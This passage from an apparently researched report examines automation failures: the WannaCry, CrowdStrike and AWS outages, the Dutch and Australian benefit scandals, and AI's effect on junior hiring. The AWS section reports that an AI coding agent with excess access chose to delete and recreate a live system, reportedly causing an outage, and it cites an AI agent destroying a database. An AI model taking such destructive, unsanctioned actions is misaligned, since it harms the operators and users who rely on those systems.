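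Officials do not appear to have blamed AI agents for any market crash in 2025 or 2026. The nearest warning is about investors' optimism about AI. Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB, told G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter published on 31 August (FSB, 2026) that heavy borrowing in bond and equity markets was interacting with this optimism and with high valuations, and could amplify a future fall. People could easily call such a crash an AI crisis. But if borrowing and overpriced shares caused it, the obvious response would be tighter limits on borrowing, which might do nothing about the decisions that financial firms are handing to AI.

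## WannaCry, CrowdStrike and the cloud outages: failures of shared infrastructure

Failures of shared computer systems are harder to connect with automation than the flash crash, in which automated trading clearly played some part. People usually blame a virus, a bad update or a careless supplier, and they fix whatever they blame. Several large failures between 2017 and 2026 followed this pattern and led to little international rule-making.

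### WannaCry, May 2017

On 12 May 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry began to encrypt files on computers around the world and demand bitcoin to unlock them. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), hospitals and surgeries cancelled 19,500 appointments and five hospitals had to divert ambulances, Hern (2017) reported in the Guardian. The attackers had not singled out the NHS, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Chatham House estimates that the attack cost the NHS £92 million and around $8 billion worldwide.

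A security researcher stopped the attack that same evening by registering a web address. WannaCry's code tried to contact that address and shut down if it got an answer. Establishing who was responsible took much longer. The United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea in December, seven months after the attack.

WannaCry led the British government to centralise its response to cyberattacks and give cyber risks a place in its main emergency unit. The National Audit Office found that the health department had received a warning about cyberattacks a year before WannaCry but did not formally respond in writing until July 2017, two months after the attack.

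Chatham House finds that WannaCry produced very little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction over such an attack or a prepared way to respond. After Chernobyl, by contrast, the IAEA could convene experts within weeks. Worldwide criticism of WannaCry did help to clarify that states should not target hospitals and similar services, but a UN group of experts had been developing such norms since 2015. The norms also cover what states do to each other's hospitals, and don't address how heavily hospitals rely on their computers.

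Chatham House credits the quick response to informal contacts between companies and officials. That success may also have weakened the case for an international body, because governments have little reason to negotiate a treaty on future emergencies if one researcher can end a global one the same day.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the attack exploited, but the NHS and many other organisations had not installed it everywhere. The attack showed the need to install security updates faster, but seven years later CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and caused a much larger failure.

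CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty file, and more than 8 million Windows systems crashed and restarted repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a file of rules for recognising a type of attack. Each rule could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st place. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the software tried to read information that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

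An automated checker had approved the file because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 pieces of information. The checking software in the hypothetical food supply fails in the same way. Microsoft certifies releases of CrowdStrike's main software, but only with the rule files current at the time, so the certification could not cover a file sent out months later. CrowdStrike also did not release these files in stages. A staged release could have revealed the problem on a small number of machines first.

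Recovery took about ten days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the Windows installations of its software were running again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, so the variety of operating systems in use limited the damage.

CrowdStrike said the faulty rules were separate from its AI detection tools, so this was a failure of automated updating, not of an AI system. The company corrected the mismatch, added tests, introduced staged releases and let customers choose when and where to install such files. A congressional subcommittee questioned a CrowdStrike executive that September, but Congress passed no law in response.

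### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On 19 October 2025, a failure at its data centres in northern Virginia started an outage of about 14½ hours. Thousands of websites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or worked badly, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software engineering newsletter.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. One program writes plans for which addresses to use, and several copies of another program put the plans into effect. On the night of the outage, one copy ran unusually slowly while a faster copy applied a newer plan and started to delete outdated ones. The slow copy had checked much earlier that its plan was current, so it replaced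 the newer plan with its old one. The faster copy then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service in the affected region.

The software could not repair this itself, so engineers had to step in. They found the source of the problem within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but most of the outage was still to come. A system that manages AWS's servers had built up more work than it could clear, and AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Later in the morning, automated health checks took working equipment out of service until engineers disabled the automatic removal.

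The news site The Register suggested that the outage lasted so long because experienced staff had left, taking their knowledge of the systems with them. If so, it would be an early example of lost human skill making an automated failure harder to reverse. But AWS did not discuss staffing in its account, and an unfamiliar failure in a system of this size could have taken hours to fix anyway.

Afterwards, AWS turned off the faulty address software worldwide, planning to turn it back on once the problem was corrected. This temporarily took a task away from automation, which no regulator did after the flash crash. But DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of address records, so keeping them up to date by hand would hardly be practical.

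When AWS failed, the EU already had a law requiring financial firms to plan for the failure of important technology suppliers. This law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied since January 2025. In November 2025, European supervisors put AWS on the list of suppliers they would oversee directly. They had been preparing that list since long before the outage, so AWS's inclusion is weak evidence that the outage changed policy. Britain had a similar scheme, but the Treasury had not yet put any company under it at the time of the outage.

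### Did an AI tool cause an outage at Amazon?

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had contributed to at least two AWS outages. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. Engineers had let an AI agent called Kiro change a system, and the agent decided to delete and recreate the system. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the interruption mainly affected China.

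Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, no customer had asked about it, and the alleged second outage had never happened. It also said the same mistake could have been made with any tool or by hand. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the error but pointed out that an AI agent had made it.

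These accounts can be reconciled. Someone gave Kiro too much access, and Kiro may then have used it in a way few engineers would have chosen. Tighter permissions would prevent a repeat, but whether to let agents change live systems at all is a separate question.

Outsiders cannot easily check either version. AWS promises public technical reports only on problems with broad and significant effects, and by Amazon's description this one was too small to qualify. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed the episode as an AI incident. But *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (OECD, 2026) is a machine-written summary, so it adds little independent evidence.

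A similar dispute followed in March, after failures of Amazon's shopping site. In one failure, more than 22,000 users reported problems, and Amazon blamed a software deployment, according to Fortune (2026). *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes internal documents that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents.

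Amazon replied that AI had been involved in only one of the recent incidents, and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company classed this as a user error with unusually wide effects, and updated its guidance. Even on Amazon's account, an engineer had relied on AI advice about a live service. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues had become so reliant on AI that they essentially stopped reviewing code.

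### The outages of November 2026

Much larger failures came in November 2026. On the 12th, Microsoft's email service went down for most of a day. British police forces could not receive online crime reports, and a European bond repurchase stopped, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*. A credit rating agency estimated the insured losses at $300 million to $500 million.

The next day, a network fault led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to ground flights across the country, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and a classified government network also had problems within days. Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the disruptions set off panic buying.

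Many people suspected that AI was involved in the outages. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that the homeland security secretary suggested AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a less direct connection. AI models had found thousands of software flaws in a few months, so companies had to install far more fixes with less time to test each one. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and blamed this increase in patching.

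Clayton's explanation only loosely fits the accounts given by the organisations involved. Microsoft cited increased traffic, reduced server capacity and a bug that had gone unnoticed for three months. The FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were a decades-old kind of cascading failure and had nothing to do with AI-written code.

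The timing may also have been partly coincidence. The outage tracker Downdetector received nearly 6 million reports from American users in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages over the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

Leaving aside the summer's break-ins by AI agents, officials do not appear to have established AI as the direct cause of any major infrastructure failure in 2026. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the main incidents mostly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Some involved ordinary automation. In February, for example, a cleanup program at the internet company Cloudflare misread an empty value as an instruction to remove every address block of a certain type, and withdrew about 1,100 of them before engineers intervened.

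### Why dependence rarely counts as the cause

People who investigate an outage usually ask what was different that day. They might find a missing update, a badly written file or an unlucky sequence of events. Dependence on automation was the same the day before, when everything worked, so it does not stand out as a cause. It has more effect on how much harm the outage does. A timing fault in Virginia affected many people because thousands of companies relied on AWS without a working alternative.

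The company whose system failed tends to write the fullest account, because it has the records and the expertise. CrowdStrike and AWS published detailed and fairly candid reports. But even a supplier that is honest about its own errors may have no reason to ask whether its customers depend on it too much.

| Failure | Cause given | Main response | Decisions returned to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Missing security updates | Stronger national cyber response | None |
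| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Mismatched software and weak testing | More tests, staged releases, customer control | When to install certain updates |
| AWS, October 2025 | Timing fault in address software | Software repairs and limits on automatic removals | Control of addresses, temporarily |
| AWS, December 2025 | Misconfigured access | Compulsory peer review for access to live systems | Approval of such access |
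| Microsoft, November 2026 | Bug, increased traffic and reduced capacity | Software fixes | None reported |

Most of these diagnoses seem correct, and the remedies fit them. But the diagnoses give an international body little to act on, because a mandate over AI would not cover a router fault or a missing update, even if AI had sped up the work that led to it.

If a minister too quickly blames an outage on AI and engineers then trace it to old network equipment, people may take the next warning about AI less seriously. It would be better for investigators to report separately on what set off a failure and what made it so harmful. They could then criticise a hospital for having no way to work without its computers, whether a criminal, a software bug or an AI agent had disabled them.

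### Do sector remedies reduce dependence anyway?

Remedies can reduce reliance on automated systems without mentioning AI or delegation. CrowdStrike's customers can now hold back an update while others try it. Amazon's peer review requires a second person to agree before someone gets access to a live system, which could stop an AI agent's mistake as well as a human one. Both measures limit delegation, and the companies adopted them far more quickly than governments could have agreed on a treaty.

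However, each measure covers a small part of the problem. CrowdStrike's controls are optional, and a customer who delays updates stays exposed to new attacks for longer. AWS intended its return to manual control to be temporary. The EU's rules may make a bank less dependent on a single supplier, but not less dependent on automation. None of the measures requires organisations to keep enough trained staff to work without their automated systems.

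The remedies can also conflict, since WannaCry was a reason to install updates quickly and CrowdStrike was a reason to test them first. If AI keeps finding flaws faster than people can test the fixes, companies will have to accept more risk of attacks or outages, or let AI do more of the testing and installation. Relying more on AI may well be the safest option for any one company, but it would also give AI more of the work of keeping shared systems running and leave fewer people who know how to do that work when the automation fails.

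## Automated benefit decisions in the Netherlands and Australia

Harm from automated government decisions can be slow to attract notice because it reaches people one letter at a time, and many of them may assume that the mistake is their own. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly demanded repayments from tens of thousands of parents. In Australia, the government pursued hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients for unlawful debts under a scheme nicknamed Robodebt. Both practices continued for years after officials had been warned, and both ended in scandal and large payouts, but their influence on international rules is much harder to trace.

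### A benefit system designed to run like a machine

The Netherlands has paid part of parents' childcare costs since 2005. About 583,000 households were receiving this money when the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the benefit. A division of the tax authority pays it in advance and later reclaims anything it thinks it has overpaid.

The fullest account of what went wrong is the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag's *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for benefit disputes, recommended a clause letting officials depart from the standard rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in essence that a division making so many payments had to work mechanically and that exceptions would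 disrupt it. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

The division was then stricter than the law required. If parents had not paid their full share of the costs, or if a signature was missing, it reclaimed the benefit for the whole year, although most of them had already spent it on childcare. The government's lawyer had advised in 2009 that each case needed individual assessment and that smaller, proportional repayments were possible. The poorest parents generally received the largest benefits, so they faced the largest repayment demands.

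When the division suspected a childcare provider of fraud, it could stop payments to every parent who used that provider before examining any individual family. Senior officials assumed, without any data, that about 80% of these parents were at fault.

Staff also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which ruled out a repayment plan based on what they could afford. Parents who fell behind risked losing their cars or homes. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received this label from 2012 to 2019. A later check of a sample found the label unjustified by current standards in 94% of cases.

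### How much did the Dutch algorithm decide?

In 2013, news broke that a Bulgarian gang had collected Dutch benefits using false addresses. The benefits division responded with a model that scored claims for childcare and rent benefits by their risk of error. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims and used a few dozen indicators. For childcare claims, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch, and the data protection authority later judged its use discriminatory. Each month, staff examined the claims with the highest scores.

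A government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), suggests that this model played a limited part in the affair. The model selected almost 93,000 claims, and staff decided all of them, cutting or stopping the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. But only about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people selected are among the affair's more than 43,000 recognised victims, so most victims got into trouble some other way.

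The study also found no sign that staff treated claimants selected by the model more harshly than those whose claims came from other checks. If anything, the other claimants fared slightly worse. When parents did not fully answer a request for documents, staff sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases selected by the model, but in only 14 of 197 comparison cases.

The agency's own employees reviewed these files, although two outside professors validated the method. The reviewers did not judge whether the model had been right to select anyone. Officials also used the risk scores more widely than the study's sample shows. According to a letter to parliament on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication site, they added the scores to other fraud investigations, including some by the team whose cases led to group stops.

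Still, the Dutch state seems to have delegated its judgement more to rigid rules than to software. People were involved in the decisions, but they had little room to use their judgement and were under some pressure not to. From 2013 the division had €25 million a year for extra checks and had to recover that sum by paying out less. A memo from February 2016 proposed giving the intent label, without any check, to every parent who owed more than €3,000, so that staff could quickly clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The inquiry could not establish whether anyone had carried this out. Requiring a human decision-maker does little to preserve human control if that person has to apply rigid rules without using judgement.

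### Robodebt took people out

Robodebt fits the definition of delegation better. Australian welfare payments depend on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's income figures cover much longer periods. The scheme averaged those figures across fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The student's income for the year was A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The system would calculate that the student had A$500 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits. According to an expert report for the later public inquiry, summarised on Austaxpolicy, averaging assumed stable earnings all year, which was unlikely for students and for many people without standard full-time jobs.

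Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, the system applied it automatically unless people supplied other information that the department accepted. The Royal Commission inquiry found, in a passage reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, that the aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on the department's side. The change also left the people accused to do the investigating, which might require payslips from as far back as 2010.

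With automation, the department set out to start as many reviews in a week as it had usually made in a year, according to Information Age. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) puts the number of notices at 20,000 a week, with a reported error rate of 20%. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

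### Years between warning and remedy

| | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| First warning inside government | 2009, from the government's lawyer | January 2015, before the cabinet considered the scheme |
| First harm | By about 2010 | 2015 |
| Public exposure | August 2017 for one group of families, mid-2019 for the wider practice | Late 2016 |
| End of the practice | December 2019 | November 2019 |
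| Compensation | From December 2019, and unfinished in October 2026 | A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020 |

In Australia, unlike in the Netherlands, most of the delay came after the public knew about the problem. Robodebt was "the subject of heavy public criticism" by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the inquiry. Exposure alone was not enough to stop the scheme, which the government kept for almost three more years.

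Neither affair was a focusing event in Birkland's sense while the harm was happening, because the harm was spread over years and officials knew of it before the public did. The shock came when investigators put the individual cases together.

### Why the warnings went nowhere

Dutch officials raised the problem several times. In August 2013, civil servants told the social affairs minister that reclaiming a full year's benefit was a very severe punishment for parents who hadn't known the rules. In late 2014, others told the junior finance minister much the same. But the finance ministry ran the benefit and the social affairs ministry set the rules, so each could treat any change as the other's responsibility. Ministers usually heard about particular cases and did not ask how many others were like them. Routine reports covered totals and targets. Two former ministers said that a "layer of clay"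 in the tax authority had kept bad news from reaching them.

In a March 2017 memo, a legal specialist in the benefits division advised compensating the parents in one group case, but managers did not follow the advice. Parliament obtained the full memo only in late 2020. Outside checks also failed. The Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so the tax authority could cite court rulings as proof that it was acting lawfully.

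The Australian failure involved more deliberate concealment. In January and February 2015, the social services department told the agency designing Robodebt that averaging might need a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet never explained that the scheme would rely on averaging, and the Royal Commission found it misleading, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. The commission also described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

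Australia's ombudsman investigated early and received 331 complaints in five months. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report (2017) concentrated on the system's usability, transparency and planning. It found that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt", as quoted in Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). The department agreed to all eight recommendations, and in April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) praised its "significant progress". Later that year, a court ruled the scheme unlawful. The recommendations were a particularly unhelpful narrow fix because they made an unlawful system easier to use.

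### Who exposed the harm

In the Netherlands, complaints from parents led the national ombudsman to report in August 2017 on the tax authority's treatment of 232 families. The government treated this as an isolated case. The junior finance minister told parliament that nothing had shown that the parents were harmed unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. In 2019, journalists from the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws asked about the grounds for suspecting these families of fraud. Officials checked and found that the evidence was too weak. Members of parliament kept asking for documents, and in November they got the tax authority to pause forced collection in similar cases.

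The Conversation credits the Australian outcome to community activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid. None of these worked quickly by itself. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that a tribunal rejected the use of averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme carried on. Successful challenges to individual debts did not stop the department from sending the same kind of notice to other people.

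### Compensation was faster than reform

The Dutch cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, 29 days after the inquiry reported, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats in the March election. The resignation helped the victims less than the compensation the government had already begun to pay.

By the end of 2023, 69,000 people had applied for redress. By March 2026, recognised victims had received more than €40,000 on average, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). About 19,000 parents had claimed for further losses, such as a home or a job, and 3,300 of those claims were complete. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* puts the budget for the whole operation at close to €12 billion, about 480 times the annual cost of the extra checks of 2013. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde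 Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October that the government would probably miss its target of finishing by the end of 2027.

Money cannot repair all of the harm. *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), by the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, examines the lasting effects on children whom the authorities removed from affected families.

The redress operation also shows how hard it is to bring back human judgement at scale. About 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee to assess their actual losses individually, which would have taken another 15 years. The government asked them to choose a faster route based on standard amounts, and the long wait gave them good reason to accept, even though they had already suffered from a system that ignored individual circumstances.

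Both countries changed the practices that had caused the harm. The Dutch government stopped running the risk model in November 2019, although only because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. It introduced proportional repayments the next month. In December 2022 it opened a public register in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use, though at first they had no legal duty to take part. A register could help outsiders discover a risk model, but it would not have revealed the all-or-nothing rule.

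Australia stopped raising debts solely on the basis of averaged income in November 2019. The Royal Commission, set up in August 2022, recommended in July 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services and a body to audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* adds that agencies should publish their algorithms and the rules built into their systems so that independent experts can examine them. Services Australia, which now runs welfare payments, says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, fully or in principle. These reforms concern how agencies automate decisions and do not settle how many decisions people should keep. Questions of personal responsibility took longer, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*, an investigation of six people referred by the Royal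 Commission, did not appear until March 2026.

### Did the affairs shape European rules?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. This wording closely matches the Dutch affair, and it was already in the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, three months after the Dutch cabinet fell. But the Commission had been preparing AI legislation since before the Dutch inquiry began, and neither the Netherlands nor Robodebt appears in the Act. The affair probably made these provisions easier to defend, though the text and the dates are not enough to show that it produced them.

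The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also adopted a convention on AI in 2024. It requires governments to provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. Dutch parents lacked such remedies for years. The organisation knew about the affair, because its advisory body on constitutional law, the Venice Commission, published an opinion on it in 2021 at the request of the Dutch parliament. But that opinion concerned the legal protection of citizens in the Netherlands, and the convention doesn't name the affair either.

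In the clearest documented link, an existing European rule affected the Dutch case, not the reverse. Officials permanently shut down the risk model in July 2020 because it did not comply with the EU's data protection law, according to a government letter on Officiële bekendmakingen. The data protection authority later fined the finance ministry €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data, including in the model. As with the IAEA after Chernobyl, it helped that a law and a body with a mandate were already in place. But that mandate covered personal data, so the authority could punish the use of nationality data but had much less scope to act on demands to repay a full year's benefit over a missing signature.

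The AI Act has a similar gap because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Dutch risk model learned from examples, so the Act would probably cover one like it. Robodebt followed fixed rules, so a European copy would probably fall outside the Act, even though Robodebt harmed far more people than the Dutch model appears to have.

### Would investigators who relied on AI have found the problem?

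Exposure took years, even though several features of these affairs made it easier. The agencies' records showed who had received a demand and for how much, so governments could identify victims and repay them. Robodebt's flaw was simple enough to show with one payslip. Journalists were free to publish, and ministers had to answer to parliament. Elected politicians also had reason to care about angry voters. Kulveit and colleagues fear this might be less true of a state that needed its citizens less.

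Modern AI systems are far more complex than the Dutch risk model, so their decisions would be harder to challenge. At parliament's request, the Dutch government published details of how its model worked, but an official analysis in 2022 explained why nobody could determine afterwards whether the model had been right to select a particular person.

An ombudsman might use AI to sort complaints, a newspaper to search leaked files, and judges to summarise cases. If their systems used the same model as the benefits agency, they might all make the same mistake, such as treating a missing document as a sign of fraud. Several checks would then offer little more protection than one.

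Human investigators can share an agency's assumptions too. The Australian ombudsman accepted that the system calculated debts accurately, and the highest Dutch court for benefit cases for years upheld all-or-nothing demands. AI might have done better in some respects. It could have compared the 331 Australian complaints and identified averaging as the common cause, and a small legal aid office could have used it to check thousands of debt notices. Cheap AI analysis would probably help claimants more than agencies, which already have staff and data.

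Much would depend on whether investigators could obtain evidence from outside the agency's own systems and still had people able to judge it. As a fairly cheap safeguard, an independent office could pick some decisions at random every year and have trained people work through them from the original documents. If these checks began before agencies automated most of their decisions, they would also provide a record of human judgements to compare with later ones.

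## Entry-level jobs and companion chatbots: slow change with and without a shock

Investigators could eventually find the victims of the Dutch and Australian benefit systems because every demand for money left a record, but there is no such record when a company decides not to advertise a job. Young people are finding it harder to start careers in office work, and AI may be one reason, but no single event has made governments respond. Emotional reliance on chatbots has also grown gradually, but a few deaths made it a public issue and led to new laws within two years.

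### A 19% gap among young workers

Some of the most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models and divided them into five groups. "Exposed" therefore describes a worker's occupation, and the employer may not use AI at all.

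Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed groups had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have had 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 at the start. They had 89, a shortfall of 19%, nearly half of which is jobs that were never added. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

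The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because young workers in exposed occupations became more likely to leave or lose their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to carry out tasks for them rather than to help with their own work.

Government records are consistent with this. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found that hires of people aged 22 to 24 dropped in the industries most exposed to AI soon after ChatGPT's release, and that their employment there fell by 12% over the next ten quarters. But the speed of the drop gives some reason to doubt that AI caused it. According to Employ America, a research group, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they were using AI in September 2023, so most of the firms that cut back early can't have been replacing trainees with it.

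Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only about 9 points after adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees. Graduates may be struggling for some other reason, or AI may be reducing their employment because it is good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach.

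### Remote work as a rival explanation

The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Even without AI, remote work could reduce junior hiring, because beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when their colleagues are elsewhere. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested both explanations on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

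Taken separately, AI and remote work each seemed to explain a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler modelled both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also favours remote work, because the junior share in all four countries was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, according to the newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that a New York Fed analysis also linked rising unemployment among young graduates to remote work and not to AI.

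However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, their estimate fell only from about 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young employees up to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler measure the balance between junior and senior hires up to 2025. The gap in the ADP data kept widening into 2026, when remote work was no longer new, so AI probably explains part of it and perhaps a growing part. But adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates together lowers the estimate to about 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant.

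This dispute affects what governments should do. Lambert and Schindler think better management could solve the problems that remote work creates for beginners, and that AI would require more dramatic remedies. A minister who wanted to delay could reasonably say that economists do not yet agree which problem the country has.

Unemployment figures give the minister another reason to wait. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined American survey data for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer, so they compared these months with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking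 raised the rate by nearly two points, but they again found no significant increase on previous years.

These findings can be consistent with a 19% gap, because unemployment figures would miss much of a change that moves people into different work. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a hotel counts as employed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in exposed ones, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

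### A job that was never advertised

Suppose an accounting firm that usually hires 20 trainees a year hires only 16 this year because software now prepares the first drafts. The firm dismisses nobody and has nothing to announce. If 400 people apply, the firm rejects 384, and it would have rejected 380 of them anyway. Neither the applicants nor the firm can know which four would otherwise have been hired. If the firm advertises fewer positions, those four may never apply.

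Almost none of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event apply to the loss of entry-level jobs. It happens through thousands of separate budget decisions, so it has no date. It is spread across many cities and industries, and the people affected don't know that they belong to a group. American law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which gives journalists and politicians a date, a place and a number to use, but employers don't have to give notice of jobs they decide not to open. The harm can be seen only by comparing actual hiring with an estimate of what hiring would otherwise have been, and economists disagree about that estimate.

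The spread of AI among firms has no obvious turning point either. Between 17% and 20% of American businesses were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, a trade publication, puts the share at just over 21% for the second quarter. Some of the rise from 3.7% in 2023 comes from a change in the survey's wording. The question used to cover AI in producing goods or services, and since November 2025 it has covered any business function, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). The share also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that these firms employed 32% of workers.

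Managers seem to expect further cuts in junior hiring. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. On average, managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more so for beginners than for experienced staff. In an experiment within the survey, some managers imagined needing extra capacity for routine work, such as maintaining data, and others for work that required judgement. Those who imagined work requiring judgement were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by about half a point on a five-point scale. They also thought it slightly more important for a person to review the AI's output.

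These are stated intentions about a hypothetical case, and actual hiring may differ. But the answers are a little worrying for human control, because managers want experienced people to check what AI produces while expecting to hire fewer of the beginners who would later have that experience. As in the hypothetical food supply, where firms stopped employing planners, the shortage of experienced people would appear only years later, when few people would connect it to hiring decisions made in 2026.

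### Did any layoff or market fall serve as a shock?

A large layoff is much easier to see than a vacancy that never opens, because it has a date, a number and people who know they have lost their jobs. In February 2026, the payments company Block announced it would cut about 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools allowed smaller teams to do more. In the same month, shares in software and legal data companies fell sharply after Anthropic released AI tools for office tasks such as reviewing contracts.

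Both events attracted a lot of attention, but neither appears to have led to a binding rule on how far companies may replace people with AI. Investors treated Block's announcement as good news, and its share price jumped. The fall in software shares mostly hurt investors, who could sell and buy something else. It was also hard for the public to tell how far AI was responsible, because companies have reason to describe ordinary cost-cutting as an AI strategy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu cite, called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing.

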